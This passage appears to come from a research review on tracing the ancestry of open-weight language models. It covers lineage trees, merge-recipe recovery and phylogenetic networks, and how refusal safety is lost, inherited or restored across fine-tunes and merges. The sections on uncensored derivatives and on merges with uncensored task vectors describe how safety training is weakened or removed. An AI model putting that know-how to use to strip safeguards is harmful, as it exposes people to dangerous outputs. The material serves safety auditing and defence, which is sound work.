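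They also tested four derivatives each of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. On average, the Llama derivatives scored 1.4 points higher on safety than their instruct model, and the Qwen derivatives scored 2.3 points lower than theirs. With only four models in each group, one unusual derivative can change the average considerably.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models. The only ones it matched to their parents were the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, which were generally less safe than their parents. In the most extreme case, one kind of attack produced unsafe answers from the DeepSeek-trained model 58.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the instruct model that the researchers treated as its parent. Some of the other parents were base models, which had little or no safety training to lose.

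The evidence therefore supports using ancestry to decide which models to test first, since a wrong guess only means the auditor tests some models in an inefficient order. It does not support declaring a model safe because its parent was. An unsafe parent can also have a descendant that someone has retrained to refuse harmful requests.

### Counting losses instead of models

Many unsafe models can result from a few losses of a safety property. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of models on Hugging Face whose makers deliberately removed their safety training. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and separates 3,471 original uncensored models from 8,164 repackaged copies, which other users had usually compressed to run on ordinary computers.

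In a lineage tree, each copy inherits its loss from an original. Copies make up 70% of the total, so counting every unsafe repository as a separate loss would overestimate the number of losses more than threefold. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, so an auditor who found them all would have about 2,000 unsafe models but at most 192 losses to explain.

The originals, however, can't all descend from a few unsafe ancestors. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one uncensored model. The producers started from several unrelated families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, and a Qwen model can't inherit a loss from a Llama model. This resembles parallel evolution in tumours, except that the selection pressure comes from people who want models that don't refuse.

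The figure of 3,471 is an estimate of the number of separate losses, and it may be too high. The census counts repositories, so the same weights may appear more than once under different names. Some producers may also have started from a model that was already uncensored, in which case their model inherited the loss. The census also found 547 merges, which are harder to count because a merge may have both safe and unsafe parents.

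The census provides a lot of information about the deliberate removal of refusals but almost none about accidental loss. 10a Labs found the models mainly by searching for words that producers use to advertise them and by going through the uploads of known producers. A developer who weakened a model's refusals by accident would have no reason to use those words and may not even know it had happened.

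The most useful lesson for an auditor is that different kinds of branch need different probabilities of loss. A safety property is seldom lost on a branch leading to a compressed copy, but very often lost on one leading to a model advertised as uncensored, unless the parent was already unsafe. The first calculation above ignores this difference because it uses a single probability for every branch.

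### When siblings change in the same way

Two sibling models that lose a property separately may do so under the same pressures. Laufer and colleagues found signs of such shared pressures in Hugging Face's metadata for each model, such as its licence, languages and intended task. They followed the fine-tuning links that uploaders had declared among 1.86 million models and measured how similar the metadata of related models was.

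Laufer and colleagues found that, on average, siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. The opposite would usually be true if every child changed at random.

The reason is that the changes tended to go in the same direction. About 15% of 320,065 children had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of these changes fitted a single ordering, roughly from restrictive to permissive. Children also listed fewer languages and more often listed only English. Their model cards were about half as long as their parents' and more often contained automatically generated text, probably because many developers used the same software.

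When the parent model is missing, features that its children acquired independently under shared pressures can look inherited. Suppose a parent has a restrictive licence, supports ten languages and has a long model card. Two developers fine-tune it, and both choose a permissive licence, list only English and upload a short, automatically generated card. A researcher who saw only the children would naturally but wrongly conclude that the parent had all three features.

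Two developers could likewise weaken a safe model's refusals independently, by fine-tuning it on the same popular dataset. In Han and Takahashi's audit, one publisher had trained both a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same harmful data. If both became less safe, they could not have inherited the loss, because they share no ancestor. If the publisher had used two Llama models instead, the loss would have looked inherited from their parent.

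This weakens the argument for a single loss. The original calculation treated losses in the two siblings as independent. Suppose instead that when one sibling loses the property, the other has a 0.5 probability of losing it too, because their developers often use the same data. Two separate losses now have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045, compared with 0.1 for one loss at X. Given that both siblings lack the property, the probability that they lost it separately rises from 0.08 to 0.31.

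Siblings that lose their refusals separately may fail on much the same prompts as siblings that inherit a single loss, so the auditor may not be able to distinguish the two cases by comparing failures. Chang and colleagues' models with a shared base had almost identical weak spots even though each had gone through safety training separately. Testing the parent is more informative. If the parent is unavailable, the siblings' training data may show whether a shared dataset is a plausible cause.

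Laufer and colleagues' results show that developers who have never met often make similar choices, which is enough to make the assumption of independence doubtful. But they studied descriptions of models, not their behaviour, and developers can change a licence without touching the weights, so the results don't show how often siblings lose safety for the same reason.

### Where the tree comes from

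An auditor placing a loss on a tree should not build the tree from the lost property. Suppose a safe root has two safe children, X and Y, and each has one safe child and one unsafe child. The property was lost twice, once in each family. A tree built from refusals would group the two unsafe models together because they behave alike, and would give them a common ancestor that never existed. The loss would then appear to have happened once, in that ancestor.

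This mistake is easy to miss because patterns of refusal can carry a lot of information about ancestry. Chang and colleagues took one model derived from each of the 75 base models and compared its failures with those of the 75 siblings. The closest match was the true sibling every time, and with 50 randomly selected prompts it still was 98% of the time.

The test worked partly because all the models had received the same safety training. A derivative that no longer refuses anything fails on every prompt, so it has no pattern left to match. The method would therefore be least reliable for these models, whose ancestry an auditor most wants to know.

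Weights are a safer basis for the tree. In their 1–2-billion-weight models, Han and Takahashi found that fine-tuning changes aligned with the refusal direction hardly more than random changes would. Outputs can also work if the prompts are unrelated to safety, such as the mathematics prompts that Yax and colleagues used for PhyloLM. The auditor can then add the safety results to the finished tree, much as cancer researchers build a tree from passenger mutations before asking where a driver mutation arose.

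The safety studies described here mostly avoided the problem by using known or declared parentage. Chang and colleagues knew which base model each of their models came from because they did the safety training themselves. Han and Takahashi found derivatives through the parents that uploaders declared, and Laufer and colleagues also relied on declared links. Wu and colleagues inferred a tree but did not add safety scores to it. These results therefore don't show how accurately an auditor could place a loss on a tree with inferred links.

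Errors in the tree would affect the result in predictable ways. If a method reverses the link between a safe parent and its unsafe child, the loss will look like a recovery. Correcting this by assuming that safety never returns would again make the shape of the tree depend on the safety results. If an ancestor is missing, the auditor can only place the loss between the last safe ancestor and the first unsafe descendant, a span that may include several rounds of training by different people.

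Mistaking a sibling for a parent is more serious, because it can hide an independent loss. Suppose two children of a safe model each lose the property. If the method makes one the parent of the other, the tree will show a single loss that the second model inherited. MoTHer is prone to this mistake when siblings are very similar, and siblings trained on the same data are likely to be both similar and unsafe because of that data.

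An auditor can partly guard against such errors by keeping every tree that fits the weights about equally well, as cancer researchers do when several clonal trees fit the same samples. If all the trees place the loss on the same branch, its position doesn't depend on which of them is correct. If they place it on different branches, the auditor can use the disagreement to choose which ancestor to test next.

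## Merged models: descent from several parents

A merged model combines the weights of several parents, but a lineage tree allows each model only one. No tree can therefore represent a merge correctly, so keeping several candidate trees does not help. An auditor who traces a merged model back along a tree will test one parent and miss the others.

Merging is popular because it takes little compute. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that it requires no further training and that a merged model needs no more compute to run than any one of its parents. Merged models have topped public leaderboards, and free tools such as MergeKit let people make them without much expertise.

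### How people merge models

Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1, 1). One developer fine-tunes it and gets (1.1, 1), and another gets (1, 1.2). A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the model it started from, so the two task vectors here are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2). Someone could merge the two models in any of these ways:

- Linear averaging takes a weighted average of the parents. With 60% of the first and 40% of the second, the merge is 0.6 × (1.1, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 1.2) = (1.06, 1.08).
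- Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by a chosen number and adds the results to the base. Multipliers of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same merge as before, but the multipliers don't have to add up to one. Adding both task vectors in full gives (1.1, 1.2).
- Spherical interpolation, or slerp, goes from one parent to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. Going 40% of the way from the first parent gives about (1.062, 1.083).
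- TIES is for parents that changed the same weight in opposite directions. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) summarises it as trimming each task vector, resolving the conflicts of sign and then averaging. If one parent raised a weight by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.1, TIES keeps only the increase of 0.3, while a plain average would be an increase of 0.1.
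- DARE sets a random part of each task vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If it keeps 60% of the entries, it divides them by 0.6. In the example, the merge's first weight then has a 60% chance of being 1.1 and a 40% chance of staying at 1, which averages 1.06.

*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) rearranges the formula for task arithmetic to show that the merge is a mixture of the parents and the base, with shares that always add up to 1. If the multipliers add up to 0.8, the base has a share of 0.2. If there are two parents and both multipliers are 1, the base has a share of −1.

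Slerp is almost the same as linear averaging for most real merges, because the parents' weights point in nearly the same direction. Bin Adil and Aamir expect TIES and DARE to add noise around a linear mixture without shifting the parents' shares. That is true of DARE, but not always of TIES. In the example, the parents' changes don't conflict at any weight, so TIES keeps each change in full and produces (1.1, 1.2), whatever shares the developer intended.

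Merging works best when the parents share a base model. Song and Zheng explain that such models stay close together in a low-error region, and that the extra error from averaging two of them is at most proportional to the squared distance between them. In separately trained models, corresponding features are in different neuron positions, so averaging the models mixes unrelated features. The parents of a merge are therefore usually siblings or other close relatives, which makes them hard to tell apart.

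### What a tree does with a merge

The merge at (1.06, 1.08) is 0.089 from the first parent, 0.100 from the base and 0.134 from the second parent. A method that links each model to its nearest relative would make the merge a child of the first parent and omit the second parent, which accounts for 40% of its ancestry.

Even that link is unreliable. A half-and-half merge would be at (1.05, 1.1), 0.112 from each parent and from the base, so measurement noise would determine whether the tree showed it as a child of one parent, a child of the other, or a sibling of both.

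A merge can also be closer to the base than its parents are, because averaging shrinks changes that only one parent has. If the parents are 0.1 and 0.2 from the base, a merge of 80% of the first and 20% of the second would be 0.089 from it. The developer NagaYu measured the same effect in real weights while building a prototype named Stemma (separate from the question-based tool of that name). A 60/40 merge was 0.00068 from the root, and its parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 from it. A method that assumes later models are farther from the root would therefore place this merge before its parents.

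Researchers who need a tree either leave merges out, as Ogawa and colleagues do, or use a rule to pick one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps the parent with the most downloads, because listing a merge under every parent would inflate the lineage counts. This is reasonable for counting, but download counts don't measure how much a parent contributed. If the second parent in the example had more downloads, the tree would show only the 40% parent.

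### Testing whether any tree fits

The four-point condition checks whether four models could belong to a tree. Four models can form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of the distance within one pair and the distance within the other. On a tree, the two largest of the three sums must be equal.

To see why, suppose a middle branch separates A and B from C and D. The paths from A to C and from B to D both cross that branch, as do the paths from A to D and from B to C. These two sums therefore contain the same branches and are equal. The paths from A to B and from C to D don't cross the middle branch, so the third sum is smaller.

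With squared distances, the example gives these sums:

| Pairs | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| Merge and second parent, first parent and base | 0.018 + 0.010 = 0.028 |
| Merge and first parent, second parent and base | 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048 |
| Merge and base, first parent and second parent | 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.060 |

A tree requires the two largest sums to be equal, but here they are 0.048 and 0.060, so no tree fits. A real child of the first parent, also 0.089 from it but moved there at right angles to all the earlier changes, would fit a tree, with sums of 0.048, 0.068 and 0.068.

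*A geometric relationship of F2, F3 and F4-statistics with principal component analysis* (Peter, 2022) describes the same geometry for human populations, with gene-variant frequencies in place of weights. Squared distances equal path lengths on a tree because the changes on separate branches are at right angles. Population geneticists use the difference between two sums of squared distances as a standard test for mixed ancestry. If successive updates are not at right angles, squared distances don't add up along the tree, and the condition can fail even when no models have been merged.

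For AI models the assumption usually holds. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied 176 language models in 16 families and compared the updates that separate a base from two of its children. The median cosine between the two updates was 0.0006, almost exactly a right angle. But two Gemma models from the same institute had a cosine of 0.58, two GPT-2 models had a cosine of 0.96, and three small Qwen models had practically identical updates.

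The example breaks the four-point condition because the merge's update overlaps with both parents' updates, while the parents' updates don't overlap with each other. A model fine-tuned directly from the base on the training data of the other two models could produce the same pattern. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to look for a merge but doesn't prove there was one.

### Recovering the recipe

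Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merge. The user supplies a list of candidate parents, preferably with their shared base. The tool then works on its usual samples of weights, which is enough because merging combines the parents position by position. It has three steps:

1. Require the shares of all the candidates, including the base, to add up to one.
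2. Subtract the base from the merge and from every other candidate, which leaves only task vectors.
3. Find the shares that bring the combined task vectors as close as possible to the merge's own difference from the base, by minimising the sum of the squared errors (least squares).

In the example, the merge minus the base is (0.06, 0.08). Only 0.6 of (0.1, 0) plus 0.4 of (0, 0.2) gives this result, which leaves a share of 0 for the base.

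Without the first step, 0.96 of the base plus 0.1 of the second parent would also give (1.06, 1.08), with no contribution from the first parent. Real models have far more weights than there are candidates, so exact ties like this are rare. But the candidates' full weights typically have cosines of 0.99 or more with one another, so small amounts of noise could produce almost any shares. Their task vectors are usually nearly at right angles, which makes the shares much easier to determine.

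Any mixture of sibling models resembles any other sibling, so a close fit is not evidence of merging. ModelDNA therefore compares the error left by the best mixture with that left by the best single candidate. The mixture removes nearly all of the single candidate's error for an exact merge, but it still removes about 25% for a model that is merely a sibling of one candidate. ModelDNA classifies a model as a merge only if the mixture removes at least 30%.

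### Three models with known recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested ModelDNA on three models whose ancestry was public. One of them, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in proportions that vary by layer. Its attention matrices come entirely from one parent in the first layer and entirely from the other in the last, with the proportion rising and falling in between. Its feed-forward matrices follow the reverse pattern. ModelDNA recovered the attention proportions with a correlation of 0.999 and a maximum error of 0.048. The correlation for the feed-forward proportions was 0.970. The only visible error was in the first layer, where the parents are so similar that almost any proportion would fit.

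The tool also reported overall shares of 0.644 and 0.356 for this merge, and the mixture removed 78% of the error. The shares are a poor summary of the recipe. Both published curves average one half, so the uneven split probably reflects where in the network the parents differ most. The shares also don't show that in the first and last layers the attention matrices came entirely from one parent and the feed-forward matrices entirely from the other.

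Monarch-7B is a merge of three closely related models, which its developer combined using DARE and TIES. The published shares are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. modelDNA estimated them to within 0.011, at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with −0.01 for the base. However, the tool did not certify the model as a merge, because the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error. DARE had kept 60% of each task vector's entries and scaled them up, which adds random noise about 80% as large as the vector, and no mixture of the parents can reproduce that noise.

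AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch alone. Given Monarch and two decoys as candidates, modelDNA assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 and reported a single parent. The noise from DARE interfered when Monarch was the model under test, but it probably helps here. AlphaMonarch inherited Monarch's random deletions, as a tumour cell inherits passenger mutations, and no other candidate has them.

The test on three models shows that the method can work but not how often it fails, especially since Bin Adil and Aamir knew the right candidates in advance.

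### Where the fit breaks down

The first difficulty is that parents can be nearly identical. If the second parent had moved in the same direction as the first but twice as far, to (1.2, 1), a 60/40 merge would be at (1.14, 1). A mix of 70% second parent and 30% base would be at the same point. ModelDNA warns the user when two task vectors have a correlation above 0.95, and two of Monarch's parents had a correlation of 0.987. Its estimates for Monarch were still accurate, but a user without the published recipe could not have known that.

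An incomplete list of candidates is more dangerous because the result can look ordinary. If the second parent were missing from the example, the best fit would be 60% of the first parent and 40% of the base, which looks like a weakened copy of the first parent. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors but not Monarch, it assigned one of those ancestors a share of 0.44. It did not classify the model as a merge, but the shares reflected diluted ancestry rather than any step a developer had taken.

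Users also mostly have to find the candidate parents themselves. When modelDNA scans a model against its database, it suggests a merge only if the model matches two different families. Most merges that work have parents from one family, so the scan will miss them.

Fine-tuning after merging weakens the evidence of a merge but may not change the fitted shares. Suppose fine-tuning moves the example merge 0.1 in a third direction, at right angles to both task vectors. The nearest parent is then 0.134 away and the best mixture 0.1 away, so the mixture closes only a quarter of the gap, but the fitted shares are still 0.6 and 0.4. Bin Adil and Aamir put the typical score of a fine-tuned merge at about 40%, not far above the threshold, and longer training would lower it.

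When a merged model is merged again, the order of the merges is lost. If someone combines the example merge half-and-half with a third model, the result is 30% of the first parent, 20% of the second and 50% of the third. A single three-way merge with those shares would have exactly the same weights, as would a merge of the first and third models to which someone later added 20% of the second. Adding the intermediate merge to the list of candidates helps only if it has changes of its own, from fine-tuning or from DARE. If it is an exact mixture of the first two parents, the fit can't distinguish it from a combination of them.

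The user also has to know which model is the merge, because the first parent in the example is also a perfect mixture of the other two models, with a share of 1.67 for the merge and −0.67 for the second parent. A negative share suggests that the user has mistaken a parent for the merge, but it isn't proof, because people sometimes subtract a task vector deliberately to remove an ability.

Finally, modelDNA rejects any merge that changes the number of layers. Some developers stack layers from several models instead of averaging them, so layer 20 of the merge may be layer 12 of a parent. Each layer still has a single parent, so Zhang and Goldstein's method would suit these merges better. It compares every layer with every other layer, and it recovered how SOLAR-10.7B was constructed.

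### Other methods that look for several parents

Most other methods detect parents one at a time, without estimating each parent's share. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares models' attention patterns and tests EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models that share an architecture. The merge scored 0.97, 0.96 and almost 1.00 for similarity to its three parents. These scores don't establish that all three contributed, because another fine-tune of the same base might score as high. The cosine similarity between weights was 0.999 for all three parents and has the same weakness.

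The same study includes FuseLLM-7B, whose makers combined three models using their output probabilities. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with those of Llama-2-7B, but 0.02 or less with those of its other two sources, OpenLLaMA and MPT. FuseLLM has one parent if we count only inherited weights, and the other two sources are teachers. People use the word "merge" for combining either weights or outputs, so a model whose card lists three merged models may have fewer than three parents.

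*FNF* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that are active together, and it matched EvoLLM-JP-7B to the same three parents. It uses independent component analysis, a method for separating signals that have been added together, on the grounds that merging adds models together. The analogy is loose because merging adds the parents' weights, which does not make the merged network's activity a simple sum of its parents' activity.

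NagaYu's prototype estimates each parent's share of a merged model. In its developer's tests on four merges, it identified no false parents and found 79% of the true ones on average, but only 58% for the two TIES merges. TIES discards part of each parent's changes, which could explain the lower figure, although four merges made by the tool's own developer are little evidence.

Li and colleagues ask only whether a merge can be placed below the base. Their method compares two models using a third relative, called the witness. The directions from a base to two of its children are nearly at right angles, while the directions from one child to the base and to its sibling partly coincide. The method therefore picks as the parent the model from which the directions to the other two overlap less. With one witness, it correctly placed the merge below the base in 96–97% of tests with TIES and slerp.

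The witness must be a relative that did not go into the merge. In the example, using the first parent as the witness gives an overlap of 0.60 at the base and 0.45 at the merge, which would wrongly make the merge the parent of the base. Outsiders often don't know which models went into a merge, so they should try several witnesses. Qiu and colleagues' provenance sets could also include several parents, but nobody has reported testing them on merges.

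### How this differs from a mixed tumour

The arithmetic resembles that used to separate clones in a bulk tumour sample, where each measured frequency is also a weighted average. But a tumour's clones remain in separate cells, so single-cell sequencing can distinguish them. A merged model has only one set of weights, which does not contain the parents as separate parts that could be examined individually.

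Using the algebra in *Learning to Recover Task Experts*, one can recover the first parent from the example merge by subtracting the second parent's contribution and rescaling the rest, which gives ((1.06, 1.08) − 0.4 × (1, 1.2)) / 0.6 = (1.1, 1). If the second parent is unknown, infinitely many pairs of models could have produced the same merge. Still, modelDNA has an easier task than a program that analyses tumours, because its candidates are complete models that anyone can download, while the tumour program has to infer the clones as well as their proportions.

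A human population with mixed ancestry is a closer match, because its members inherit a blend of their ancestors' DNA. *The geometry of admixture in population genetics* (Oteo and Oteo-García, 2024) estimates the proportions by least squares, with a formula that gives exactly 0.6 for the first parent in the example. The method also has to deal with random changes after the mixing, which correspond to fine-tuning after a merge.

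A common test for mixed ancestry measures the angle between the directions from the mixed population to its two sources, which should be more than 90°. For the example merge the angle is 180°, because the merge lies on the line between its parents. If fine-tuning moves the merge more than about 0.11 at right angles to that line, the angle falls below 90° and the test fails, even though the merge's ancestry has not changed.

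To remedy this, Oteo and Oteo-García measure everything along directions defined by other, related populations. Random changes in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to those directions, so they mostly drop out. ModelDNA does something similar by fitting along the task vectors, which is why its shares can survive fine-tuning that prevents other tests from detecting the merge.

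### Phylogenetic networks

Biologists have studied descent from several parents for much longer, because species sometimes interbreed. A phylogenetic network extends a tree by allowing hybrid nodes, which have more than one parent. In *Identifiability of local and global features of phylogenetic networks from average distances*, Xu and Ané (2021) give each line into a hybrid node a number between 0 and 1, which is the proportion of genetic material inherited through that line. The numbers at each hybrid node must add up to one. In a lineage network of the example, the merge would be a hybrid node whose two incoming lines have the numbers 0.6 and 0.4.

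Solís-Lemus (2026), in *Evolving view on phylogenetic networks*, distinguishes explicit phylogenetic networks, in which every node stands for an event, from split networks, which only display conflicting groupings in the data. A split network of AI models would show that no tree fits the data, but its internal nodes would not represent models.

A network is identifiable if no other network would produce the same data. If two networks would produce the same data, collecting more data of the same kind can't settle which is right. Identifiability depends largely on the loops in the network. Every hybrid closes a loop, because its two lines of ancestry separated at some earlier ancestor. Biologists call a network level-1 if no two of its loops share a branch.

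| Feature | What researchers know | The equivalent among merges |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Not identifiable from the usual data | Known if the base model is documented |
| Level-1 network with loops of five or more nodes | Identifiable from several kinds of data, apart from the root | Isolated merges of distant relatives |
| Loop of four nodes | Average distances don't show which node is the hybrid | A base, its two children and their merge |
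| Loops that share branches | Not identifiable in general from average distances | Two different merges of the same two parents |
| Hybrids of hybrids | Hard or impossible to detect | Merges of merges |

The example is a loop of four, where the hybrid can't be identified from distances. Xu and Ané's result concerns average distances, and each of a merge's squared distances is smaller than the corresponding average by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.012. But each of the three sums in the four-point condition includes exactly one distance to the merge, so this difference cancels when the sums are compared. The sums show that the four models form a loop, but not which of them is the merge.

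A merged model that has not been fine-tuned after merging can be recognised for a different reason. It lies exactly on the line between its parents, so its distances to them, 0.0894 and 0.1342, add up to the distance between the parents, 0.2236. Fine-tuning moves the model off this line, which weakens the evidence.

These results are less discouraging for model repositories than for biology, because the base and the parents are often still available in a repository. A researcher can then fit each merge to its candidate parents separately, without inferring the whole network at once. Biologists generally see only living species, at the tips of the network. Inferring a whole network of merged models would be difficult, since two people who merge the same popular models in different proportions already create loops that share branches. Solís-Lemus notes that most methods for inferring networks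 specialise in level-1 networks, where loops do not share branches. The biologists' limits apply fully when the parents have disappeared, or when someone merged models privately and published only the final one.

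## What the parents' safety says about a merged model

Suppose an auditor has correctly identified a merged model's parents and their shares. In the auditor's tests, the parent with a 60% share refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the parent with a 40% share refuses 45%. If the merged model's refusal rate were the weighted average of its parents' rates, it would be 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 45 = 75%, and the auditor could skip testing it.

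Song and Zheng's limit on the extra error from averaging two related models suggests that merges behave smoothly, which gives some reason to hope that merging safe parents produces a safe model. But the limit applies to average error on the training objective. Harmful requests are a tiny part of most text, so that average can stay low while the merged model's answers to them change completely.

A merged model's weights are a linear mixture of its parents' weights, but its behaviour need not be a linear mixture of theirs, because a network multiplies each layer's output by the next layer's weights. For example, if a model's output is the product of two weights, parents with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both output 0, but their equal merge has weights (1, 1) and outputs 1.

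### Adding an unsafe parent

The best-known warning is a 2024 paper by Hasan Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They found that a misaligned parent can make a merged model unsafe even when the other parents are aligned. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, note that this result is based on answers to fixed harmful prompts, scored by an automatic classifier.

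Ma and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 120 merges. They started from three instruct models and added a task vector from either a mathematics fine-tune or an uncensored model, using four merging methods and five multipliers from 0.2 to 1. They gave each merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed.

Safety did vary fairly smoothly with the multiplier on the uncensored task vector. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests before merging, 46% at a multiplier of 0.6, and 61% at 1. The result at 0.6 is close to the 44% that a proportional rise would give. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17% before merging to 54% at 1, but reached only 31% at 0.6, where a proportional rise would give 39%.

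With the mathematics task vector, harmful answers fell to as little as 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of this drop to the way the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B already gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests, and adding either task vector increased that share. The choice of merging method made almost no difference.

They also tried to identify dangerous task vectors before merging. They compared each instruct model with an uncensored version to find the directions in which the weights had changed most, then measured how much of a new task vector lay along them. The overlap was 0.99 for the uncensored model, partly because that model defined the directions, and 0.001 for mathematics. But a different uncensored model, made by further training, also had an overlap of 0.001, and merging it raised Qwen's harmful answers from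 20% to 47%, so a low overlap doesn't guarantee safety. Ma and colleagues tried to predict the size of a loss from the weights and did no better than chance.

### The base model as a safety floor

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruct models with their base models. Instruct models tend to be overconfident, and the team wanted to correct this without losing accuracy. They tested the safety of nine merges for each of two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. A higher score means a safer model on the toxicity test, but more dangerous knowledge on the hazardous-knowledge test.

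| Share of the instruct model | Gemma, toxicity test | Qwen, toxicity test | Gemma, hazardous knowledge | Qwen, hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 60.3 | 56.2 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct model) | 86.4 | 82.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

The merged models' toxicity scores are far from proportional to their parents' shares. With 90% of the instruct model, proportional scores would be 82.1 for Gemma and 80.6 for Qwen, but both scored about 58. Mixing in 10% of the base model removed about two thirds of the Gemma instruct model's advantage over its base, and all of Qwen's.

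Distance may partly explain why these merges behaved so differently from Ma and colleagues' uncensored ones. Among Han and Takahashi's small Llama models, the base model was more than five times as far from the instruct model as a derivative with its refusals removed. Song and Zheng's limit on extra error grows with the square of the distance, so it would be about 29 times as high for a merge with the base as for one with the derivative. The two teams also tested different kinds of behaviour, which may be another reason for the difference.

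Hu and colleagues argue that the base model sets a "Safety Floor". They say that merging another model with it adds no new risk because the base model is already public, and that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone".

Their own results contradict the claim that a merge is at least as safe. All nine Qwen merges scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on toxicity, and 15 of the 18 merges scored higher than both parents on hazardous knowledge. These differences are small, and neighbouring merges have similar weights, so the nine low toxicity scores are not independent pieces of evidence. But averaging weights does not guarantee a minimum level of safety. The Gemma toxicity scores don't support the claim either. The base model and the first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, perhaps because they answered every question the same way. If so, the test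 could hardly have shown a merge to be worse than the base.

Hazardous knowledge probably rose because these merges contain more knowledge overall. On a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a Gemma merge with 40% of the instruct model scored 44.3%, compared with 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the instruct model.

The claim about new risk is more persuasive, since anyone who wants a model without safety training can download the base. But base models are bad at following instructions. On a test of this skill, Gemma's base model scored 19%, its instruct model 77%, and the merge weighted 90% towards the instruct model 76%. That merge is almost as useful as the instruct model but keeps only about a third of its advantage over the base in toxicity. Neither parent has this combination, and a developer who tested only the merge's abilities would see no sign of a problem.

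### Equal shares with unequal effects

Safety is also more than one property, and a merge can keep one while losing another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma instruct model to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm, and another to refuse jailbreaks. They then merged the two in equal shares.

| Model | Harm graded correctly | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
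|---|---|---|---|
| Grading parent | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing parent | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Midpoint of the parents' scores | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Slerp merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merge with DARE and TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

A parent that refused almost nothing barely reduced the merged model's refusals, so one unsafe parent doesn't always make a merge unsafe. However, the ability to grade harm almost entirely disappeared. Every merge scored below the roughly 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four grades.

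The two task vectors were nearly at right angles, so fine-tuning had not moved the parents' weights in opposite directions. But the refusing parent had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading parent on about 9,000, and the refusing parent's task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. When two vectors have equal shares in a merge, a much longer one has a much larger effect. An auditor who recovers a merge's shares with modelDNA should therefore also check the lengths of the task vectors.

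Even the lengths don't fully explain the result. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing parent on only 9,000 examples, which greatly reduced the number of large weight changes. The linear merge still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly and refused 58.8% of jailbreaks. The merge with DARE and TIES changed far more, grading 20.0% of prompts correctly and refusing 29.2% of jailbreaks. With these parents, the choice of merging method mattered a great deal, unlike in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

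### Merging to restore safety

Developers can also use merging to undo some of the safety loss from fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) proposes merging a fine-tuned model with the instruct model it came from, and reports that this reduces the loss without additional safety data. In a lineage network, the instruct model is both a parent and a grandparent of the merge.

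In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared this with a more selective method. They trained a second model on public safety data, then merged it into the fine-tuned model only at layers where the fine-tuning change departed too far from the difference between the base and instruct models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers, for four models fine-tuned on school mathematics.

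| Model | Instruct model | After fine-tuning | Merged with the instruct model | Selective merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 9.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 28.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% | 22.1% | 17.7% | 10.1% |

Merging with the instruct model mostly produced a model whose safety fell between that of its two parents, though the Qwen-2 merge was slightly safer than both. It also lowered Qwen-2.5's mathematics score from 77.0% to 65.7%, while the selective merge scored 78.4%. The selective merge could be safer than the instruct model because its other parent had received extra safety training.

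*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) also reports large safety gains from adding alignment task vectors to medical and financial Llama-3 models, with little or no loss of specialist ability.

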